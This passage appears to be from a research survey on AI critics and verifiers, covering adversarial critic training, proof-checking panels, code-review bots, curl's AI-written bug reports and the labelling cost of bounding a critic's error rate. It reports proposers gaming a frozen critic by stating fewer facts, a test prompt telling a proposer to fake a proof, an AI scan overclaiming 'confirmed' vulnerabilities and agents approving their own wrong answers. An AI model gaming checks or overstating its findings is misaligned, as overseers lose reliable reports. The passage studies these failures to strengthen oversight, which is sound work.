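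The evidence that the reward tracks real quality is limited. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the same best result as gpt-oss-120B for 89.5% of 200 prompts, but two language models can share a preference that people don't have. Human reviewers compared texts for 50 prompts and, in 42 cases, preferred the text from the proposer trained with the TAIScore critic to the text from the original proposer. This is evidence that the writing improved, but the comparison didn't test whether the weaknesses the critic named were real.

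### Filtering a weak critic by outcome

Developers can discard critiques that don't work instead of training the critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticise a stronger model's answers. They kept a critique only if it passed a check for relevance and usefulness and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the strong model to favour, without seeing the critique, the same words it would have favoured after reading it.

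The outcome filter passes a critique in which the weak critic wrongly objects to the strong model's correct answer if the strong model ignores the objection, because the final answer is still right. Only the relevance check can remove such a critique.

The strong model's average accuracy on a test of following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. Its average accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the training data, then fell to 39.3% after ten. The paper's headline figures are the highest values reached during training, which makes the gain in science look more secure than it is.

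Jin and colleagues also tested the weak critic without any training. They gave the strong model 16 tries at each instruction and counted a success if any try was right. The strong model succeeded on 77.8% of instructions alone and 90.8% with the critic. They then reused critiques, choosing where possible ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the model still succeeded on 88.0%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from revising at all, though the comparison did not test revision without a critique. The critique mattered more on difficult science questions, where the model succeeded on 83.8% alone, 90.4% with the critic and 83.3% with the harmful critiques.

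### Catching a proposer that adapts

All these critics face a problem if the proposer keeps learning, because it may stop making the errors the critic knows how to find, or hide them better. In *RLAC*, the critic and proposer train against each other. The critic names one error it expects to find, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input that makes a program fail. An outside validator then checks the claim. If the critic is right, it earns a reward of 1 and the proposer earns 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

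Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if answer a to task s passes check c, and 0 otherwise. The proposer tries to maximise the average of R, and the critic tries to minimise it:

max over proposers, min over critics, of E[R(s, a, c)].

A perfect critic would find a failing check whenever one existed, so the proposer could win only with answers that pass every check. The objection is also its own evidence, because it identifies the check that fails.

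For biographies, the validator compared the disputed fact with Wikipedia. In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training, rather than only disputed ones, raised the share to 86.7% and took 439,000 checks instead of 77,000. The same method, FactScore, settled disputes in training and measured final accuracy, so any errors in it could affect both.

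Wu, Zhang and colleagues ran two further experiments with the smaller Qwen3-4B to test what the method depends on. In one, they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, and the share of correct facts fell slightly, from 61.9% at the start to 60.7%. In the other, they froze the critic and trained only the proposer.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
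|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic that keeps training | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With the frozen critic, the proposer improved its share of correct facts partly by stating fewer facts. By the end of training, about 81% of the facts that the frozen critic challenged were correct, compared with about 82% of all the proposer's facts on the test topics, so the critic did little better than picking facts at random. For the critic that kept training, about 60% of the challenged facts were correct, so it still found errors more than twice as often as it would have by picking at random.

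The pattern was similar for code. Over three rounds, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The proposer benefited only slightly, solving 93.3% of the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval with the critic that kept training and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two tasks.

In this game, the critic must always challenge some part of the answer, and it gets no reward on a flawless answer, whichever part it challenges. It therefore learns where errors are likely to be but not whether an answer contains any. It would need further training or a separate test before anyone could treat a lack of objections from it as evidence that an answer is correct.

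### A critic that adapts to help

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, also train the critic and proposer together, but with a shared aim. Their proposer is an agent that acts in simulated environments such as an online shop or a household. The environment scores the agent's first attempt, the critic explains what went wrong, and the agent tries again. If the scores before and after are s₀ and s₁, the critic's reward is

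ln[(1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)],

where η is a small constant. This gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale. With η = 0.01, a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.06, and a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.61.

The critic sees the score of the first attempt before it writes, so it never has to judge whether the attempt succeeded. The reward therefore has the same gap as the refinement reward, and nothing in the training makes up for it.

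With Qwen3-4B as the agent, performance averaged 77.9 over four environments, compared with 70.6 for reinforcement learning without a critic. With Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were 79.0 and 74.1. Li and colleagues also report that a frozen critic's advice becomes less useful as the agent improves, which the experiments with biographies and code suggest as well. Both papers support updating the critic along with the proposer, though error rates measured before an update may not hold after it.

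### Training agents to weigh one another's answers

In multi-agent discussion, the agents themselves have to criticise what they read. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, start from the model in which discussion leaves an agent's expected belief in the right answer unchanged. They add a "private critique", meaning extra weight that an agent gives to some answers after examining the reasoning behind them. If the agent has a total weight of S and a belief of p in the right answer, its expected belief after one round is

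p + δ / (S + C),

where C is the total weight added in the round. The critique advantage δ is the weight that the private critique gives to the right answer, on average, minus the weight it would give if it simply followed the agent's existing belief.

In the earlier example, an agent with a total weight of 5 read five answers, and its expected belief stayed at 0.6. Suppose its private critique now adds a weight of 1.8 to the right answer and 0.2 to the wrong one. Dividing that weight of 2 according to its existing belief would have added 1.2 to the right answer, so δ is 0.6, and its expected belief rises to 0.6 + 0.6/12 = 0.65. Later rounds help less because the total weight keeps growing.

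To increase δ, Liu and colleagues have a model answer a mathematics problem eight times. They pick two of its answers, usually the most common and second most common, and show them to the model in random order. The model then answers again. The first and later answers each earn +1 if right and −1 if wrong.

The table shows the average accuracy of five copies of a model on four sets of competition problems, before and after one round of discussion. The comparison models received ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems.

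| Model | Training | Vote before discussion | Vote after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% |

After ordinary training, discussion raised accuracy by less than a point or slightly lowered it. After self-debate training, it added 1.7 to 4.9 points, though it still lowered the trained 4B model's accuracy by about a point on the easiest of the four sets. Voting among independent answers from the trained 8B model reached 65.0%, which is more than discussion achieved. The vote used four answers per problem on the easiest set and 32 on the other three, where it took about three times as many answers as discussion.

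The reward depends only on the final answer. A model can earn it by finding the flaw in the wrong solution or by ignoring both solutions and solving the problem again. Accuracy after discussion doesn't distinguish between these, so the results show that the model learned to use such discussions well, but not that its criticisms are sound.

### Which methods need to know the answer

Most of these methods get their reward from tasks that people can easily check, although the main reason to want a sound critic is to judge work that is hard to check.

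| Method | Where the reward comes from | Needs ground truth for training? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert grades for proofs and critiques, later labels from the models themselves | Yes, at the start |
| Self-play debate | A judge's verdict | Not for the debaters' reward |
| Critique-RL | An answer key | Yes |
| TAIScore | A model judge | No |
| Filtered weak critiques | An answer key and a relevance check | Yes |
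| RLAC | An outside check of each objection | Yes, but only for the disputed point |
| Critics for agents in simulated environments | The environment's score | Yes |
| Self-debate | An answer key | Yes |

Methods that need an answer key are least informative about fields that lack one. RLAC requires less, since someone only has to judge one specific objection at a time, but its experiment with random verdicts shows that these judgments must be reliable. TAIScore needs no ground truth, so it provides the least evidence that its critic is right.

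A critic trained with labels doesn't need them once it is in use, so it might still work in a field without labels. In the closest test here, which is a modest one, Xi and colleagues tried their 7B critic on two sets of mathematics problems it had not trained on. On SVAMP, a set of school word problems, it raised accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7%. On TheoremQA, whose questions require university-level theorems, it raised accuracy only from 19.4% to 21.4%.

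## Records of working systems: mathematics and code review

Developers also use critics when nobody yet knows the correct answer, as with open mathematical problems and software changes that engineers are about to adopt. Records of this use include difficulties that tests on labelled errors mostly leave out, such as failed calls to a model, badly worded questions and engineers who stop reading the critics' comments.

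### A proof panel that could not accept

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026), from Berkeley, traces every model call in a system of language models that searches for proofs. The system worked on an open problem about interactive error-correcting codes, in which Alice conveys a message to Bob by exchanging bits with him while an adversary erases some of them. Mathematicians have found a code that survives the erasure of 3/5 of the bits and proved that no such code survives the erasure of 2/3, but the exact limit is unknown. No proof assistant was available to check the system's informal proofs.

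The proposer wrote proof attempts, and a coordinator sent each one that the proposer claimed was complete to a panel of three critics: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system would report success only if all three approved. Xu and colleagues ran it three times, for 186 hours in total, with a different model as the proposer each time.

| Proposer | Hours | Cost | Attempts | Attempts sent to the panel |
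|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3 | $3,517 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4 | $1,947 | 12 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9 | $229 | 15 | 2 |

The panel approved none of the 12 attempts, but 10 of its 36 reviews, all from the Claude critic, contained no judgement of the mathematics. In eight of these the system got no parseable output, and in two the call to the model returned an error. The system recorded each failure as a rejection, and a single rejection blocked acceptance, so even a perfect proof would have failed in 10 of the 12 cases. The runs finished normally, and the stored result looked the same as a unanimous rejection on the merits.

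Counting a critic's technical failure as a rejection keeps unchecked proofs from getting through, and requiring unanimous approval protects against one lenient critic. Together, however, these rules let a single technical failure block a correct proof. If each of three critics independently failed to return a readable verdict 5% of the time, the panel would block 14% of correct proofs for technical reasons alone. Xu and colleagues suggest recording abstentions separately from rejections and alerting the operator whenever a critic abstains.

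The failures changed no outcomes in these runs because the GPT critic returned a real verdict on all 12 attempts and rejected every one. They would have mattered if the proposer had found a correct proof.

Formatting failures also affected earlier systems. *MASLab* (2025) examined why the multi-agent system AgentVerse failed when run on Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024. On competition mathematics, 57% of the failures came from output in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Xu and colleagues used much stronger models and still lost reviews to parsing failures, though they did not find the cause.

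### Three disputed approvals

In three of the 12 cases, the Gemini critic approved an attempt that the GPT critic rejected. All three attempts gave the limit as exactly 2/3, and the Gemini critic described them as rigorous solutions of the open problem. A system with Gemini as its only critic would have reported a solution in all three cases.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the variety of models on the panel was essential. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because no expert judged whether the three disputed approvals were correct. The Gemini proposer also wrote 10 of the 12 attempts, so at least one of the three approvals went to a proof by the same model, and models tend to be lenient with their own work. Xu and colleagues did not run one model several times as a comparison, so a second run of the same model might also have blocked the approvals. They regard any confidence interval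 as meaningless because there are only 12 cases, all from a single problem.

### Critiques stored as results

The system also kept a library of lemmas for later attempts. A language model read every proof attempt and every review and saved lemmas that were both stated and proved in the text. Of the 93 lemmas it added during the runs, 24 came from reviews. The panel had rejected every attempt, so these 24 came from arguments against failed proofs.

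One stored lemma is that balancing p with 1/2 − p/8 gives p = 4/9, not 5/8. The arithmetic is right, but the critic was correcting a calculation in the rejected proof. A later proposer that retrieves the lemma could mistake 4/9 for an established fact about the codes. A sound objection can therefore mislead once the system removes it from its context. Other lemmas were true but useless, such as the statement that p exceeds 3/5 when p lies between 3/5 and 4/5.

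These lemmas reached the proposers. Of 1,469 answers from the library, 174 (11.8%) cited at least one lemma taken from a critique. Almost all of these answers went to the run with GPT-5.4 as the proposer, which had sent nothing to the panel but shared its library with the other runs. Xu and colleagues don't know whether the lemmas did any harm. To find out, they would have to repeat the search without them. The 69 lemmas from proof attempts had not passed the panel either.

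The same filter worked well on invented proofs. In eight attempts during a software test, a prompt told the proposer to make up an argument and claim success. The system saved an average of 0.25 lemmas from each of these attempts, compared with 3.82 from each genuine one. It had no similar protection against statements taken from critiques. Xu and colleagues suggest excluding critiques from the library or labelling each saved statement with the argument it was meant to refute.

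### Gemini and the Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind project, mentioned earlier, that screened 700 Erdős conjectures. In December 2025, the researchers ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on every conjecture that the database listed as open. Aletheia's critic, a model verifier, passed 212 solutions as potentially correct, and mathematicians then graded them.

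| Grade | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 200 accepted solutions with a clear grade, 68.5% were wrong and only 6.5% solved the intended problem. The model verifier's false acceptance rate could still be fairly low, because right answers were so rare. If every solution it rejected was wrong, it accepted 137 of 625 wrong solutions, or 22%. If some of the rejected solutions were right, the rate was higher.

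The screening was still useful. The team could not feasibly have checked solutions to all 700 problems, and the model verifier cut the number to 212. At best, this raised the share of useful solutions from 1.9% (13 of 700) to 6.1% (13 of 212). Nobody knows how many correct solutions the verifier discarded, because the experts graded only those that passed.

Better logic would not have prevented the 50 correct but unintended solutions. Many relied on wording that made a problem trivial. Some errors came from the website or from Erdős's own papers, but more often Aletheia chose a different valid meaning for a technical term because nobody had told it the website's conventions. For problem 75, it correctly solved a non-trivial question, and outside experts then found that Erdős had misstated the problem in the paper where he posed it.

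Five mathematicians read Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051. Four accepted a step justified by "standard comparison theorems", but the fifth considered it too loose. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the published paper uses a solution from another run. A critic's error rate on informal proofs therefore depends partly on who grades the proofs.

The longest step was finding out whether the solutions were new. In the February 2026 version of the paper, four of the 13 are apparently new and nine repeat or locate existing work. *From Solvers to Research* gives an earlier count of five apparently new and eight not, and the number thought to be new was once as high as nine. The number fell each time because earlier work was found in the literature, not because of mathematical errors. Problem 397, for instance, is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.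 According to Feng and colleagues, none of the four new results would merit a research paper by itself. A critic that checks only whether a proof is valid would not have detected any of these repetitions.

### Model reviewers in software companies

Software companies use critics on a much larger scale. Engineers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which colleagues review before the change is added. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI critic that reviews every pull request inside the company and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 outside it each day. The critic can read the whole codebase and run code. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with this access than when it saw only the changed lines.

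Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents search for bugs in parallel, try to filter out false objections and rank the remaining findings by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average. In one case, the system flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer later said they would not have noticed the problem.

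Both companies publish figures on how engineers respond to the comments. All the figures in the table are self-reported, and each could be explained by something other than a low error rate.

| Company | Self-reported figure | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments | Some authors changed correct code to satisfy the critic |
| OpenAI | More than 80% of reactions to comments were positive | Engineers who found a comment useless did not react |
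| Anthropic | Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect | Engineers ignored wrong findings without marking them |
| Anthropic | The share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% | The system comments more often, but not always about real flaws |

The two headline figures differ so much partly because they count different responses from engineers. When a finding is correct but too minor to act on, the engineer neither changes the code nor marks the finding as wrong. Engineers also have little reason to mark a wrong finding they have decided to ignore. If they marked only one wrong finding in ten, a marked-as-wrong rate just below 1% would mean that almost 10% of findings were wrong.

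A code change made in response to a review comment is also weak evidence of a real bug, because the programmer may have accepted a false objection, as Claude often did in the data-cleaning experiments. Engineers are presumably more sceptical than Claude, but OpenAI notes that they often made the changes with the help of Codex, its coding agent.

### Why developers accept missed bugs

The deployed critic faces the same trade-off as CriticGPT. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat more missed bugs in return for fewer false objections, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. OpenAI reports an example in a customer story about the software company Datadog, where engineers had ignored earlier AI reviewers' suggestions as too shallow or too noisy.

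Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as a formula. Let p be the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost that a correct comment saves, V the cost of checking the comment and F the additional damage from a false alarm. The comment is worth making if

pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0,

which means that p must exceed (V + F) / (S + F).

If checking a comment takes 5 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 10, and catching the bug saves an hour, the critic should comment whenever it is more than 21% sure the bug is real. If catching the bug saves only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 75%.

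With the same numbers, a useful critic may deliberately leave real bugs unreported. If a critic suspects 100 bugs, each with a 15% chance of being real and each saving an hour if caught, reporting them all would save 900 minutes but take 1,350 minutes in checking and false alarms. Reporting none is better, even though it misses 15 real bugs. For serious security flaws, however, S can be so large that even an unlikely objection deserves attention.

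Trębacz and colleagues recommend a different balance for critics that provide rewards during training. They prioritize catching as many errors as possible and accept more false alarms than they would from a deployed critic, since no engineer has to read them. The training process can also give the critic extra information about the task, whereas a deployed critic has to infer what the author intended.

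A benchmark experiment supports letting a critic stay silent. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic that watches a coding agent at work. The critic raises at most one problem at a time, and a second check blocks the objection if the evidence doesn't support it. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic and Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, the share of programming tasks solved rose from 65.9% to 73.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 32.4% to 41.3% on DeepSWE. The best competing critic came within two points on both benchmarks, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a critic helped than that this particular design was the reason.

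*Opera* also distinguishes between following an objection and solving the problem behind it. In one example, the agent added the check the critic had asked for, but the required test still failed. OpenAI's figure of 52.7% counts every change to the code, whether or not the change solved the problem.

### Bug reports from outside

Maintainers of open-source software receive unsolicited machine-written criticism. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, estimated that about 20% of the security reports sent to the project that year were low-quality AI output. Only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities. The project ended its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, on 1 February 2026.

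Two months later, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), almost every report involved AI, but 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs. The improvement coincided with newer models and the end of the bounty, so it's unclear from the figures how much each contributed.

Better reports did not reduce the work. The project received about two reports a week in the first half of 2025, and the rate had since roughly doubled. On these rough figures, confirmed vulnerabilities rose from about one to six every ten weeks, while reports that did not describe a vulnerability, each of which someone had to read, rose from about 19 to 34. Other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, though he calls his poll unscientific.

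A critic can also be overconfident in its findings. In spring 2026, the curl project received the results of a scan by Mythos, an Anthropic model. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post that quotes Stenberg, says that the report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg found the word "confirmed" amusing because the model itself had done the confirming. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he counts only one problem from that first scan, which was of low severity.

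### Missing and mistaken checks in multi-agent systems

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the most widely used classification of failures in multi-agent systems. Experts read roughly 150 records of such systems at work, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and defined 14 kinds of failure. OpenAI's model o1 then used these definitions to label 1,642 records from seven systems.

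Missing or incomplete verification made up 8.2% of the labelled failures, and incorrect verification another 9.1%. These are shares of failures, not of runs. Most of the systems ran on models from 2024 or early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The labels are also imperfect. On an expert-labelled sample, o1 found 77% of the failures, and 83% of those it reported were real.

ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together, produced a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. The reviewing agents had checked whether the code compiled but not whether it followed those rules. Cemri and colleagues found that many critics made only superficial checks, such as looking for leftover "TODO" notes, even when their prompts asked for thorough ones. Adding a step that compared ChatDev's programs with the purpose of the task improved its success rate on a set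 of programming tasks by 15.6%.

Research with newer models suggests that incorrect verification remains common. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the MAST labels to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with gpt-oss-120B. Incorrect verification may have caused many of these failures, but part of the correlation follows from the label's definition, because an agent that approves its own wrong answer has by definition verified it incorrectly.

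A system can also detect an error and do nothing about it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which classifies failures among agents that each keep their own records, lists "detection without consequence" as a separate kind of verification failure. Lowering the critic's error rate would not fix this, because the system fails to act even when the critic's objection is correct.

### Errors that nobody found

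These records include only the errors that somebody noticed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without an error message, and that language models asked to classify the failures disagree about their type.

A company can count the objections that engineers dismissed but not the bugs that both the critic and the engineers missed. Trębacz and colleagues measured how many known bugs their critic found with different amounts of computation, and they acknowledge that the test contained only problems people had already identified. With less computation, the critic's performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

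The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the writer and reviewer may share blind spots. OpenAI checks for this by comparing how often the reviewer's comments lead to code changes. This happened after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on Codex's work, though they acknowledge that the measure is indirect. But if the reviewer shared a blind spot with Codex, it would not comment on the affected code, and neither percentage would change. They also report fewer later bug fixes to accepted changes, which is more relevant evidence, but they give no figures.

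Later discoveries give some idea of what earlier checks missed. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the curl release planned for 14 October would fix 22 security flaws, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward. Some may have entered the code after the Mythos scan in spring, so the scan did not necessarily miss all 22. A developer of HAProxy, another open-source program, wrote in a comment on *High-Quality Chaos* that some recently reported bugs had been in HAProxy's code for more than ten years.

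Overlap between reports can indicate how many flaws remain, but only if the reporters search independently. Suppose two teams each find 20 flaws, and 16 are the same. The second team found 80% of the flaws the first team found, so if the searches were independent, each team found about 80% of all flaws. That puts the total at about 25, of which the teams have found 24. But if both teams used the same model, they may have noticed the same easy flaws and missed 50 others. Stenberg reports that people now send curl very detailed duplicates of one another's findings. He takes this as a sign that they use AI, so the duplicates are poor evidence that few flaws remain.

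## What it costs to show that a critic is sound

To rely on a critic's acceptances, a company needs enough expert-labelled answers to measure how often the critic accepts wrong answers. The cost depends mainly on how low an error rate the company wants to show and how long each label takes.

### How many labels

If a critic makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. This is the error rate ε at which the chance of making no mistakes, (1 − ε)^n, falls to 5%. At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a mistake therefore show that the error rate is below about 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

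Any mistake raises the number of trials needed. With one mistake, the bound is about 4.7/n, so getting it down to 1% takes 474 trials. Good critics will often fail a test that allows no mistakes. A critic with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake. It would need an error rate of about 0.035% to pass nine times in ten.

False acceptance can be tested only on wrong answers. If 5% of the proposer's answers are wrong, experts have to label about 6,000 answers to find 300 wrong ones. The other 5,700 can be used to test for false objections, and if the critic raised none, that would put its false objection rate below about 0.05%.

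A company that only cares whether accepted answers are right can save effort by labelling just those. If it finds no wrong answers among 300 accepted ones, at most about 1% of accepted answers are wrong. But this is weak evidence that the critic is sound, because 95% of the answers were right before the critic checked them. A critic that accepted 19% of wrong answers would also meet the 1% limit, and if half the answers were wrong, about 16% of those it accepted would be wrong.

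Current critics of mathematical proofs accept many wrong ones. GPT-5.5, for example, accepted 27% of the wrong proofs in the expert-labelled test described earlier. A test with 300 wrong proofs is enough to measure a rate near 27% to within about five percentage points.

### From labels to working hours

In the CriticGPT experiments, contractors spent about 50 minutes reviewing each program. The table uses that time to estimate the cost of a clean-record test in one domain, with one proposer and one critic.

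| False acceptance rate to rule out | Share of answers that are wrong | Labels needed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 50% | 600 | 500 |
| Above 1% | 5% | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Above 0.1% | 50% | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Above 0.1% | 5% | 60,000 | 50,000 |

At 1,800 working hours a year, 5,000 hours is almost three years of work for one person, and 50,000 hours is about 28 years. These figures are probably too low. The contractors caught fewer planted bugs than the models did, so a single contractor's review isn't reliable enough to serve as ground truth. Adding a second reviewer for every program would double the hours.

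Harder tasks take longer. According to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, experts need hours to days to solve a problem in FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics questions. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider AI research tasks that they expect to take 5 to 15 days of human labour, excluding time to run experiments. Checking the work may be much faster than doing it. But if experts had to repeat each research task to label the result, 6,000 labels would take at least 30,000 working days, or more than a century for one person.

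Wrong labels can also hide the critic's errors that the test is meant to find. Suppose experts label 300 of 6,000 answers as wrong, and the critic rejects all 300. The test then measures a false acceptance rate of 0%. But if 1% of the 5,700 answers labelled right are actually wrong, and the critic misses the same flaws as the experts, it accepts 57 wrong answers. Its true false acceptance rate is 57 of 357, or 16%. This is a realistic worry, because experts and critics are both likely to miss subtle flaws. Graders had missed critical errors in the full-mark olympiad solutions that Huang and colleagues re-examined, and strong critics had found them.

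### Whether a model judge can replace the labels

A cheaper plan is to have another language model label most of the answers and use experts only to correct its bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this can save at most half of the expert labels if the labeling model is no more accurate than the model under evaluation.

The theorem covers any evaluation that scores each output as 1 or 0. For a critic, the score is 1 when its verdict is correct. The judge classifies the same answers as the critic, and the substitute score is 1 when the two agree.

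Prediction-powered inference is a standard way to combine the two kinds of score. It takes the judge's average score over a large unlabelled sample, then corrects it using a small sample that has both expert labels and judge scores. For instance, if the judge agrees with the critic on 80% of answers in the large sample, but experts find the critic right 10 percentage points more often than the judge does in the small one, the corrected estimate is 90%. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, but its precision depends on the number of expert labels.

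Suppose the critic and the judge are each right on 900 of 1,000 answers. In the best case for checking the critic, they make their mistakes on different answers. They then disagree on 200 answers, and the critic is wrong on only 100 of these, so a disagreement is as likely to be the judge's mistake as the critic's. If they share half their mistakes, they disagree on only 100 answers, and 50 of the critic's mistakes go unnoticed.

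Dorner and colleagues express the saving as a factor τ. A value of 2 means that each expert label is worth two labels used without a judge. If ρ is the correlation between the expert's scores and the judge's, then

τ ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²).

The limit of two follows from a limit on ρ². Let e be the share of answers on which the critic is wrong, f the share on which the judge disagrees with it, and x the share on which a disagreement exposes a real mistake by the critic. Then

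ρ² = (x − ef)² / [e(1 − e) f(1 − f)].

A judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the critic can be right in at most half of their disagreements, so x ≤ f/2. It also can't expose more mistakes than the critic makes, so x ≤ e. If disagreements are a sign of mistakes at all, these two limits give

ρ² ≤ (1/2 − e) / (1 − e),

which is always below 1/2, so τ is below 2. In the example, ρ² is 0.44 and τ is 1.8 if the critic and the judge make their mistakes on different answers, and τ falls to 1.25 if they share half of them.

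Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method does better when experts label a random sample and the scores are all 1 or 0. More judge scores don't help, because the expert labels limit the precision of the correction. Even a highly accurate judge may not reduce the number of expert labels needed. In this example, a judge that disagreed with the critic on a random 10% of answers would be right 82% of the time, but its scores would save no labels.

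The condition is even harder to meet for false acceptances because they are rare. If 5% of answers are wrong and the critic accepts 1% of those, it makes one false acceptance per 2,000 answers. A judge could save more than half the labels needed to estimate that frequency only if it made fewer than one mistake per 2,000 answers in identifying false acceptances.

### When the saving can be larger

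The limit on label savings depends on how many mistakes the judge makes compared with the model under evaluation. If the judge makes half as many, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 4, and if it makes a tenth as many, to 20. A developer could therefore save many labels by using a strong new model to evaluate an older, cheaper critic. But there is usually no better model to judge the best critic available.

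Dorner and colleagues tested their theory on models available in 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, it stayed below 2 for every model that GPT-4 judged. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no scores helped somewhat. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, the factor slightly exceeded 2 for Llama-3-70B, whose accuracy was five percentage points lower than the judge's.

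These models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on any particular model. It assumes that experts label a random sample and that judging is about as difficult as the task. Dorner and colleagues point out that savings could be larger if a task is much easier to judge than to do, or if there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

Later methods change other assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of outputs. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses people's earlier preferences to choose which pairs of models they compare next. Such methods could save more than half the labels without contradicting the theorem, although any prior knowledge of a judge's error rates would have to be obtained first.

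### Why one test isn't enough

A critic's false acceptance rate can change without any change to the critic when a new proposer makes different mistakes. Suppose a critic catches every calculation error but misses half of all gaps in an argument. If 990 of an old proposer's 1,000 wrong answers contain calculation errors and 10 contain gaps, the critic accepts 5 of the 1,000, a rate of 0.5%. A better proposer might eliminate 900 of the calculation errors but none of the gaps. The critic would still accept 5 wrong answers, but out of 100, so its false acceptance rate would be 5%.

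A new domain also changes the mistakes, and training the proposer against the critic may change them fastest. In the biography and programming experiments described earlier, fixed critics became worse at finding errors as the proposer learned. Afrin and Shihab's proven bound for panels covers a proposer trained this way only if the panel's errors stay as limited on new answers as they were before, and a test completed before training can't establish that.

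If every question has a short final answer, the developer can reuse an answer key, so labelling a new proposer's answers takes almost no work. For proofs, programs and reports, someone has to read each new output. Suppose a company uses critics in three domains and changes the proposer four times a year. If each test takes 5,000 hours, testing in every domain after each change would take 60,000 hours a year, or about 33 full-time reviewers. Labelling 300 accepted answers after each change would take 3,000 hours a year, but it would support only the weaker claim about accepted answers.

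Repeating a test can also be impractical. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark in which experts rate models' answers to executive decision tasks, acknowledges that a different group of experts would give different ratings. As the organisation loses access to the original experts, adding newer models becomes infeasible without repeating the whole study.

### Checking the checker

To avoid this work, researchers often use a model to produce the labels or score critiques, but that model needs testing too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code directories, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with the calibrated model. Even a perfect match with the experts on all 15 directories would only have shown that the model's error rate was below about 18%.

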